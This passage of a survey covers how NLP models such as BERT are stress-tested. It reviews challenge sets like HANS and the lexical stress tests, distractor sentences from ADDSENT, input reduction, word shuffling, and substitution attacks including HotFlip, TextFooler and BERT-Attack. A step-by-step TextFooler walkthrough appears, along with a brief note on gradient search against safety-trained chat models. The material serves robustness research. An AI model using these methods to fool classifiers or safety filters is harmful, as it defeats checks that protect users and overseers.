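| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
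| Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | Not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | Not entailed | 22% | 98% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Entailed | 100% | 0% |
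| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | Entailed | 100% | 3% |

BERT applied what it had learned to several new constructions, including the subject-object swap, but it failed on passives. When the training data contained only passives that were not entailed, BERT also rejected the entailed ones, and when the data contained only entailed passives, it also accepted those that were not entailed. With "because", it replaced one blanket rule with another. It rejected the clause whichever word introduced it, and so scored 100% on clauses with "unless" in the same experiment.

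The extra training also transferred unevenly to another test. Dasgupta and colleagues had built overlap items from comparisons, such as sentences stating that a cat is or is not nastier than a dog. On the items where overlap misleads, the training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

Retraining of this kind helps to show whether a model failed because its training data lacked relevant examples or because it cannot capture the phenomenon at all. *Beyond Leaderboards* describes a general version by Liu and colleagues, who train the model on part of a challenge set. By this standard, BERT failed mostly for lack of examples, while Decomposable Attention could not represent word order.

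### Changing a single word

HANS mostly rearranges the premise's words to form the hypothesis. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) had instead replaced one word or short phrase in the premise. For example, they changed the SNLI premise "The man is holding a saxophone" to the hypothesis "The man is holding an electric guitar". Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain a failure. Three crowd workers checked each pair, and 8,193 pairs remained after this check. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

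Three models trained on SNLI lost between 22 and 33 points. The best of them, ESIM, fell from 87.9% to 65.6%. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reported similar scores for two other systems, 65.1% and 65.6%. A program that only looked up how the two words are related in WordNet, a hand-built lexical database, scored 85.8%.

The total scores are hard to interpret because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions. A system that always answered "contradiction" would score 87%, higher than any system in the study. A system that followed the overlap rule would answer "entailment" every time and score 12%. ESIM scored well above 12%, so it did not follow the rule on every pair. Glockner and colleagues advise against using the set as a main test because of this imbalance.

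Their breakdown by word pair is more revealing. ESIM scored 96% on colours but 3% on planets, which SNLI rarely mentions. Its accuracy depended on how many contradictions in the training data had contained the same pair of words:

| Training contradictions with the pair | ESIM accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM could evidently learn that two words exclude each other, but it learned this largely pair by pair.

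### Stress tests built from a model's errors

McCoy and colleagues derived their rules from sentence structure. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began with the mistakes of the best sentence encoder on MultiNLI. They sorted 100 of its errors on the matched half by likely cause. High or low word overlap accounted for 29% and negation for 13%, while 26% had no apparent cause. They then generated a large test for each of six causes and ran six models on them. The table gives the range across the models, on the matched half where there are two versions:

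| Test | Change or example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI | None | 64–74% |
| Antonyms | "I love the Cinderella story" → "I hate the Cinderella story" | 6–36% |
| Numbers | 350 pounds of cement → "less than 750 pounds" | 21–31% |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47–58% |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 40–52% |
| Length | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48–64% |
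| Spelling | Misspell one word of the hypothesis | 51–68% |

The added phrases are always true, so joining them to a sentence doesn't change its truth conditions, and the correct label stays the same. Despite the strange wording, people's labels matched the official ones for 91% of the word-overlap items and 85% of the length items, close to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI.

On the antonym and number tests, most scores were below the 33% expected from guessing. The errors were mainly false entailments, as the overlap rule predicts for two nearly identical sentences. The word-overlap test also checks for this rule, but it reduces the overlap without changing the label. On this test, the models wrongly answered "neutral" much more often.

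Naik and colleagues designed the negation test to check whether models treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. If models did, adding the word should have produced more false contradictions. False "neutral" answers rose but false contradictions did not, which suggests that the extra words lowered accuracy by reducing the word overlap between the two sentences. The drop in accuracy alone would have looked like support for the negation rule, so a challenge set is much more useful when researchers also examine which wrong answers the model gives.

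Retraining helped less on the negation test than it did on HANS. After training on examples with "and false is not true", a simple recurrent network scored 69% on the test but only 49% when the added phrase was "green is not red", because it had learned to ignore only the first phrase.

### A challenge set for translation

Translation has no fixed set of labels, so a challenge set needs another way to score outputs. In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences that each require a change of structure in French. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", which swaps the two names. Three bilingual judges answered a yes-or-no question about that change for each output and ignored all other mistakes. They were unanimous on 89% of the outputs.

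Isabelle and colleagues compared the results with BLEU, the standard automatic score, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human reference:

| System | BLEU | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 34.2 | 31% |
| Phrase-based, with more French text | 36.5 | 32% |
| Neural | 36.9 | 53% |
| Google's neural system | not measured | 68% |

The extra French text raised BLEU by 2.3 points and the challenge score by one. Switching to a neural system raised BLEU by only 0.4 points but the challenge score by 21, an improvement that BLEU alone would not have shown. The breakdown also showed where systems still failed. Google's system handled all six sentences of the type "the girl whom he was dancing with", but no system correctly swapped the names when translating "miss".

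This set shows which constructions a system can translate, but it does not predict what a system following a particular shortcut would do. It is also small, with only three sentences for many constructions, and it requires expert authors and native speakers. Isabelle and colleagues intended it to supplement ordinary test sets, which are still needed to predict performance on new text. The sentences cannot be reused for translating from French to English. A system translating "know" into French must choose between "savoir" and "connaître", but this choice does not arise when translating from French, so *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) had to introduce a new set.

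### The same training can produce different rules

The HANS results in the table above come from one trained copy of each model. Fine-tuning involves chance, since a random seed sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times and varied nothing else. The scores on MultiNLI's development set ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On HANS the runs differed widely:

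| HANS items where the rule misleads | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap items | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All subsequence items | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All constituent items | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The original 0% on subject-object swaps was therefore partly bad luck, and it does not show that BERT cannot handle them. The failures on subsequences and constituents are better supported, because all 100 runs scored far below chance on both.

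Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found the same problem in other models and tests. They trained each model with ten seeds, and scores on Naik and colleagues' number test could differ by 10 points between runs. RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained network, were unstable too. Zhou and colleagues explain this by splitting the variance of accuracy into two parts. If vᵢ is 1 when a run gets item i right and 0 otherwise, then for n items:

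Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) [ Σ Var(vᵢ) + Σ Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ) ]

The second sum adds up the covariances between all pairs of different items, which measure how much the items tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a run has an even chance of getting each of 1,000 items right. If the items are independent, the standard deviation of the score is 1.6 percentage points. If each run gets either every item right or every item wrong, it is 50 points. Items from one template are close to the second case, and Zhou and colleagues found that the covariance accounted for most of the instability. A thousand sentences from one template can therefore amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

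Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to report several runs and both parts of the variance. This matters for the debiasing methods that others have tested on HANS, because a gain from a lucky seed can be mistaken for an improvement in the method. Researchers also cannot find the better runs by choosing the highest MultiNLI score, because scores on the standard sets correlated poorly with scores on the most unstable challenge sets.

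Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 BERT models to see what distinguished them. They blended the weights of pairs of models in varying proportions and measured each blend's error on ordinary MultiNLI items. Blending did little harm within each of two groups of models, but the error rose sharply when the pair came from different groups. Models in the smaller group tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, as the overlap rule does. The larger group did better on overlap items but relied more on the constituent rule, which requires some grasp of grammar, so the seed had affected which shortcut BERT learned. In a parallel experiment on duplicate questions, longer training moved some models near the boundary into the better group, while those well inside the worse group stayed there.

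## What happens when a distracting sentence is added or the words are scrambled?

Researchers can also edit a test item and see whether the model's answer changes. A model shows *oversensitivity* if it changes its answer when the edit preserves the meaning, and *overstability* if it keeps its answer when the edit changes or destroys the meaning. Jia and Liang drew this distinction in 2017 to explain how their attack on SQuAD systems differed from earlier attacks on image classifiers.

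Image attacks exploit oversensitivity by adding noise too faint for people to notice, which changes the label the classifier gives the picture. Text has no such invisible noise, because changing even one word can change what a sentence means. The closest equivalent is a paraphrase, but programs in 2017 could not paraphrase reliably. Jia and Liang instead targeted overstability, in which a model treats sentences that look alike but state different facts as the same, such as "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." They did this by adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph. Later attacks that misspell or replace words do target oversensitivity.

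### How ADDSENT writes the distracting sentence

Their main procedure, ADDSENT, has four steps:

1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. **Invent an answer.** The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types and looks up a fixed fake answer of that type, in this case "Central Park".
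3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 hand-written rules combine them into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Correct and vet the statement.** Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer.

ADDSENT adds each surviving version of the distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph, runs the model on the result and keeps the version that produces the worst answer.

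A model that now answers "Central Park" has changed its answer even though the correct answer is the same, which looks like oversensitivity. Jia and Liang call it overstability because the model answers as if the added sentence, which is about NBC and foreign distribution, were still about ABC and domestic distribution.

ADDONESENT adds one of the approved sentences at random, without using the model. ADDANY adds ten words regardless of grammar. It starts with random common words and goes through the positions one by one, trying 20 other common words and every word of the question. At each position it keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected F1 score, so it needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. ADDCOMMON works the same way but uses only common words.

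### What the added sentences did to the scores

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on four systems and then ran ADDSENT and ADDONESENT on twelve more. These are the average F1 scores on 1,000 SQuAD questions:

| Added text | Four systems | All sixteen systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| ADDSENT | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| ADDONESENT | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| ADDCOMMON | 46.1 | not tested | not tested |
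| ADDANY | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |

People lost 13.1 points on ADDSENT but only 3.4 on ADDONESENT. ADDONESENT is the fairer comparison because ADDSENT counts the worst answer to as many as five versions of an item, and people make occasional mistakes on any version. If five groups of annotators each see one version and each group gets 5% of questions wrong through carelessness, the chance that at least one group errs on an item is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even if the added sentences mislead nobody. ADDONESENT uses a single version, and the sixteen systems still lost almost 29 points on it.

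Systems and people also made different kinds of mistakes. When ADDSENT turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the four main systems picked words from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The added sentences were mostly sound. Among 100 failures of one system, Jia and Liang found only one in which a reader could take the added sentence as answering the question.

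The systems seem to have selected the sentence that shared the most words with the question. Of the questions the best of the four systems still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it now got wrong. In a short question, changing one word removes much of the overlap between the question and the distracting sentence.

ADDANY's score of 6.7 calls for more caution because the search tailors each word sequence to one system. The system BiDAF scored 4.8 on sequences tailored to it, but 57.1 on those tailored to another system, Match-LSTM. The ADDSENT sentences transferred between systems much better. BiDAF scored 34.3 on those chosen for it and 40.3 on those chosen for Match-LSTM.

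Retraining gave a misleading improvement, as it had on some of the stress tests for NLI. Jia and Liang added uncorrected ADDSENT sentences to the training paragraphs, and BiDAF's score on ADDSENT rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then tested it with different fake answers and with the added sentence at the start of the paragraph. The retrained system scored 39.2, only slightly above the original system's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

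### Deleting words until almost nothing is left

ADDSENT leaves the question intact. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, cut the question down instead, with a procedure called *input reduction*. It measures how much each word matters to the model's answer y:

importance(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Here f(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given the input x. The procedure deletes a word of low importance, recalculates, and repeats as long as the answer stays the same.

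One SQuAD question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut it to the single word "did", yet the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question is about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph names a different practice site for each team. Input reduction removed "Broncos" first. The question then no longer identified the team, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9.

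On average, SQuAD questions shrank to 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. The reduction procedure guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, so the evidence is how short the inputs became and how confident the model remained. To check that the remaining words were insufficient, Feng and colleagues gave the reduced inputs to crowd workers. The workers' F1 score on SQuAD fell from 81 to 32. On SNLI, their accuracy averaged 47% over the three labels, compared with 33% for guessing, so some of the reduced hypotheses still carried information, which is plausible because a word such as "nobody" hints at the label by itself.

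Feng and colleagues attributed the problem mainly to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the correct label of a well-formed input, but never for giving an uncertain prediction on a malformed one. They therefore trained the models further to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers to reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions did not fall, and the average length of a reduced question rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The question about Tesla was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52.

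### Shuffling the words

Scrambling a sentence keeps all its words but destroys its grammar. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT and two of its successors on GLUE tasks with two possible answers. They took items that a model had classified correctly, half of them with each answer, and shuffled one sentence in each. In a separate test they only swapped two nouns:

| Task | Same answer after shuffling | Same answer after a noun swap |
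|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence acceptable English? | 51% | 72% |
| RTE: does the premise entail the hypothesis? | 76% | 86% |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 83% | 87% |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 84% | 97% |
| SST-2: is a film review favourable? | 84% | 98% |
| QNLI: does the text answer the question? | 89% | 94% |

A model that rejected every shuffled sentence, for instance by answering "not a duplicate", would keep its answer on half of the items. The models came close to that rate only on CoLA, which tests grammar.

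The models often needed only a few key words to answer. In film reviews, Pham and colleagues identified the word that contributed most to the model's answer and looked it up in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When the word was positive, the review was always favourable, and when it was negative, the review was unfavourable 94% of the time. On QNLI, they found 15 components of RoBERTa that matched similar words in the question and the text. Switching these off lowered accuracy on the selected items from 100% to 76%, while switching off 15 random components lowered it only to 97%.

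NLI models behaved similarly. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) shuffled MultiNLI hypotheses so that no neighbouring words stayed together, and RoBERTa kept its original answer on 79% of them. When they replaced the hypothesis with the premise's words in alphabetical order, RoBERTa answered "entailment" 90% of the time, as expected if it relied on the word-overlap rule that HANS tests. A model trained only on shuffled sentences reached about 97% of the normally trained model's accuracy on unshuffled MultiNLI items.

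In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words in both sentences of each MultiNLI pair 100 times. RoBERTa gave the official label to at least one shuffle for 98.7% of the pairs, although it scored only 90.6% on the original pairs. A program that guessed at random each time would almost certainly hit the right label at least once in 100 tries, so the average is more informative. On pairs that RoBERTa had originally classified correctly, it gave the official label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffles. The equivalent figure was 84% for InferSent, an older network, and 73% for RoBERTa on a Chinese dataset, so the behaviour is not limited to BERT's successors or to English.

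*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports experiments with networks pretrained on sentences whose words had been scrambled. It attributes most of the success of BERT-style pretraining to statistics about which words occur together.

### Is a confident answer to nonsense a mistake?

One objection to these scrambling tests is that a scrambled hypothesis may not state anything, so it can't follow from a premise or contradict it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the inference task is "technically undefined" for such input. The models also had to choose one of three labels and had never seen scrambled text in training. If the objection is right, keeping the original label is no worse than choosing another, and accuracy on meaningless input doesn't measure anything.

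Gupta and colleagues accept that these inputs have no correct label and measure confidence instead. For such inputs, a reliable three-label model should give each label a probability of about 33%. When they sorted the hypotheses alphabetically, RoBERTa's average confidence was about 95%, compared with 98% on the originals.

In defence of the models, scrambled text may not be nonsense. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2, an early language model, to search for the most probable order of a set of shuffled words. BERT scored 83.7% on ordinary MultiNLI items and 65.5% on shuffled ones, but 79.4% once GPT-2 had put the words back into a likely order, so the shuffled words still contained most of the information needed for the task. This is consistent with the 72% that Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, had scored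 on MultiNLI.

RoBERTa's confidence was too high even if the sorted words preserve the meaning. The correct label would then stay the same, so whenever the model changed its prediction, at least one of the two predictions was wrong. It changed its prediction on 21% of the sorted items, far too many for a model whose confidence was 98% before sorting and 95% after.

People did much worse on such inputs, though the comparisons are imperfect. Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to try to reconstruct damaged inputs and label them. Accuracy was 35%, compared with 77% on intact items, but the damage included deleted and random words as well as scrambling. Sinha and colleagues gave two experts 200 shuffled pairs, selected because RoBERTa had labeled them all correctly. The experts scored 58% and 38%.

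Milder scrambling disturbs people less. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) cites a study in which shuffled sentences produced a brain response similar to that of normal sentences, as long as closely related words stayed near each other. The shuffles in the NLI studies were more severe.

Noun swaps avoid much of the objection, because the edited sentence is usually still grammatical. Pham and colleagues changed "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" to "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" A question that duplicated the original does not duplicate the new one. Models can correctly keep their answer for pairs that were not duplicates before the swap, since these rarely become duplicates after it. But such pairs made up only half of the items, and the models kept their answer on 87%.

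The models could learn to recognise scrambled text when trained to do so. Standard methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy hardly changed how often RoBERTa kept its answers on damaged text. Gupta and colleagues then added "invalid" as a fourth label and trained the model on damaged examples. It recognised 97% of the damaged MultiNLI inputs, while its accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports that BERT models trained this way also became very sensitive to word order on Adversarial NLI, which they had not been trained on.

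## How do character and word-substitution attacks work, and do they keep the meaning?

Attacks on single letters and words test for oversensitivity. The attacker looks for a small edit that changes the model's output although a person would still give the text the same label. Researchers call the edited text an *adversarial example*. For an original text X and an edited text X′, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set two conditions:

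F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε

F is the label the model gives, Sim scores how similar the texts are in meaning, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. We can check whether the label changed by running the model, but similarity of meaning is much harder to check, and most objections to these attacks concern it.

Attackers can find noise that fools an image model fairly easily because a pixel's brightness is a number. They calculate the *gradient*, which measures how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker changes the model's error, and shift all the pixels accordingly. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, explain why this fails for text. Words are separate symbols, so an attacker can't change "good" by one percent. A network converts each word into a list of numbers, but a slightly shifted list usually matches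 no word. Replacing every word with its nearest neighbour gives real words but an odd sentence. Text attackers therefore have to search among whole symbols.

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the outputs.

### Misspelled words in translation

Random misspellings, chosen without any search, were enough to defeat the translation systems of 2017. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) misspelled words in French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks and had neural systems translate them into English. They scored the output with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure based on the shares of its single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human translation. If the human translation is "the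 cat sat on the mat" and the system produces "the cat lay on the mat", five of the six words match, but only three of the five pairs, one of the four triples and none of the four-word sequences do. BLEU combines these shares over the whole test set and penalises output that is too short.

These are the scores of a system that builds its representation of each word from the letters:

| Damage | Example | French | German | Czech |
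|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | noise | 42.5 | 34.8 | 26.0 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | nosie | 10.5 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| One letter replaced by an adjacent key | noide | 8.3 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| All letters scrambled | iones | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Errors that people had made | | 17.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |

Belinkov and Bisk collected the human errors from Wikipedia edit histories and corpora of learners' writing. They replaced each word that had a misspelling in their list, which affected 40% to 51% of the test words. The keyboard typos affected every word, and the swaps affected every word of at least four letters. Ordinary writing contains far fewer mistakes, so the table shows extreme cases, but scores for German also dropped substantially when only a small share of the words had errors.

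Spell-checking recovered only part of the loss on German. Google Translate scored 38.7 on the clean text, 18.6 on the text with human errors, and 25.0 after Google's spell-checker had corrected it. On Czech, spell-checking lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2. The spell-checker often suggested many possible forms of a word, and Belinkov and Bisk always accepted the first.

They then retrained the letter-based system on damaged text. The French results show what this repaired:

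| Damage in the training text | Clean test | Scrambled letters | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled letters | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| A mixture of all three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of damage restored performance on that kind but hardly helped with the others. Training on the mixture helped with all three but lowered the score on clean text by 5.5 points. The recovery on human errors may be overstated, because the training and test errors came from the same list and the system could have learned individual misspellings.

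Training on scrambled words or keyboard typos did not prepare the system for human errors. In a sample of about 40 German errors, Belinkov and Bisk found that 34% reflected pronunciation and 32% were missing letters, kinds of error that their artificial noise did not imitate. However, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that artificial errors in the training text helped another system translate text with many human misspellings on the same benchmark, so the earlier failure does not apply to all artificial noise.

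### HotFlip: using the gradient to pick a letter

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients on text after all. Their white-box attack treats each character as a row of switches, one for every symbol in the alphabet, with only the current symbol's switch on. Replacing symbol a with symbol b turns one switch off and another on. If J is the model's loss, a measure of its error, the estimated gain from the replacement is:

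gain(a → b) = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Suppose a position in a text holds "d", and the gradient of the loss there is 0.2 for "d" and 1.5 for "P". Changing "d" to "P" should then raise the loss by about 1.3, the difference between the two gradients. One run of the model and one gradient calculation give the gradients for every position and symbol. Without gradients, an attacker would need 13,800 runs to try every one-character replacement in a 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet.

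The estimate is approximate because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a flip replaces one character with another. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after each flip and explores the ten most promising sequences of edits in parallel.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four subjects. In a story about an anniversary in Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. On more than 90% of the stories, their attack made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence. A misspelling can move the network's representation of a word close to those of unrelated words. After "local" became "loral", for instance, its nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral".

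HotFlip accepted a changed word only if it was outside the vocabulary, so that a typo would not turn one real word into another. The changes had little effect on human readers, as crowd workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried the method on whole words. This needs stricter limits, since replacing "good" with "bad" also changes the correct label. They required the replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a *cosine similarity* to it above 0.8, and they did not replace function words. Cosine similarity measures how closely the lists of numbers representing two words point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1. Under these limits, the attack succeeded with one or two replacements on only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Researchers later applied gradient-guided search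 to chat models with safety training.

### One word-substitution search, step by step

Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack needs no gradients. Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "A charming film with a clever script" a 0.93 probability of being favourable.

1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability falls, much as input reduction does. Without "charming" it is 0.60, without "clever" 0.75, without "script" 0.90 and without "film" 0.91. The attack skips function words such as "a" and "with", and starts with "charming".
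2. **Propose substitutes.** It looks up as many as 50 words with a cosine similarity to "charming" above 0.7. It uses word representations that researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Suppose it finds "delightful", "cute", "seductive" and "charm".
3. **Filter them.** "Charm" is a noun here, so the part-of-speech check removes it. TextFooler puts each of the others into the review and compares the result with the original, using a network that represents whole sentences as numbers. "Seductive" falls below the similarity threshold.
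4. **Query the model.** With "delightful" the probability is 0.90, and with "cute" it is 0.62. Neither changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "cute", which did more damage, and goes on to "clever".
5. **Stop when the label flips.** "Smart" lowers the probability to 0.55, "crafty" to 0.44 and "cunning" to 0.31. The last two make the review unfavourable. TextFooler chooses whichever leaves the sentence more similar to the original, say "crafty", and stops.

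The classifier now labels "A cute film with a crafty script" as unfavourable. A reader might also find it less favourable than the original, even though every substitute passed the filters.

Ranking the words makes the attack much more effective. On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

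### Three searches compared

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with 60 versions of the text, each with one substituted word. Versions that raise the probability of the wrong label are more likely to become parents. Each new version takes every word at random from one of two parents, then receives another substitution. The search runs for up to 20 generations. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against a recurrent network 97% of the time, compared with 52% for a simpler search that added one substitution after another.

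*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them and takes substitutes from an ordinary pretrained BERT. Because BERT predicts words that fit the whole sentence, the altered text should read more fluently than text built from a fixed list of neighbours. But BERT can produce antonyms as readily as synonyms, so Li and colleagues filter out known antonyms for sentiment tasks.

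All three are black-box attacks, but they need the model's probabilities or similar scores as well as its labels. Li and colleagues compared them on fine-tuned BERT models, using long film reviews from IMDB and the hypotheses of SNLI:

| Attack | IMDB: accuracy left | Words changed | Queries per text | SNLI: accuracy left | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | – | – | 89.4% | – | – |
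| Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 14.7% | 20.8% | 613 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |

BERT-Attack changed about nine words in an average film review and one in an average SNLI hypothesis. The genetic search's IMDB result comes from only 50 reviews.

The attacks in the table differ in how loosely they define an acceptable substitute, so the genetic search's poor result doesn't show that it is the weakest search. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran the genetic search and TextFooler's search under identical limits on short film reviews. With TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's own search on 91.1%, but the genetic search needed about 3,200 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler's.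 TextFooler's apparent lead in success therefore came from its looser limits.

### Do the edited texts keep their meaning?

The researchers who designed these attacks asked people to check the edited texts, with mixed results. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, volunteers' answers for edited reviews matched the original sentiment 92.3% of the time. Jin and colleagues found that people gave the original and edited texts the same label 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on SNLI. Li and colleagues reported a larger problem on MultiNLI, where human accuracy fell from 90% on the original items to 70% on the edited ones.

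Bad substitutes are especially a problem for natural language inference, because a substitution that preserves a review's sentiment can still change whether one sentence follows from another. In an example Jin and colleagues give from their own method, the premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running". Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence changes the correct label to neutral, so a model that changes its answer to neutral is right.

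Morris and colleagues thought that earlier researchers had also asked judges the wrong question. People may call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Morris and colleagues instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's edits averaged 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed the favourable phrase "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

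The edits often introduced grammatical errors too. An automatic checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic search's. Judges shown a mix of real and edited film reviews classified 69% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They added the grammar checker and used human ratings to set new thresholds of 0.9 for the similarity between words and 0.98 for the similarity between sentences. The attack on BERT now failed on most texts:

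| Dataset | Success with the original filters | Success with stricter filters |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the three review datasets, the average rating for preserved meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The word threshold had the largest effect. Without it, the attack again succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, whereas removing the grammar checker raised its success rate by less than two percentage points. Most of TextFooler's original success therefore depended on replacing words with only loosely related ones. This is consistent with HotFlip's 2% success rate when replacing whole words under strict limits.

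BERT still made some clear mistakes. It labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but switched to positive when "film" was changed to "films". A low success rate shows only that one search found few acceptable single-word substitutions. The strict thresholds may exclude good synonyms as well as bad ones. Morris and colleagues also left open how well BERT would perform on whole paraphrases that keep the meaning.

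Attacks on translation are harder to judge, because translation has no label that should stay the same. If an attacker changes "The dog is asleep" to "The dog is awake", a good translator must produce a different output. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, therefore judge an attack by both the source and the translation. In his thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), Michel says that the edit must preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Many existing attacks were doubtful by this standard, because they could change the source's meaning. With added constraints, the attacks kept more of that meaning and still largely changed the output.

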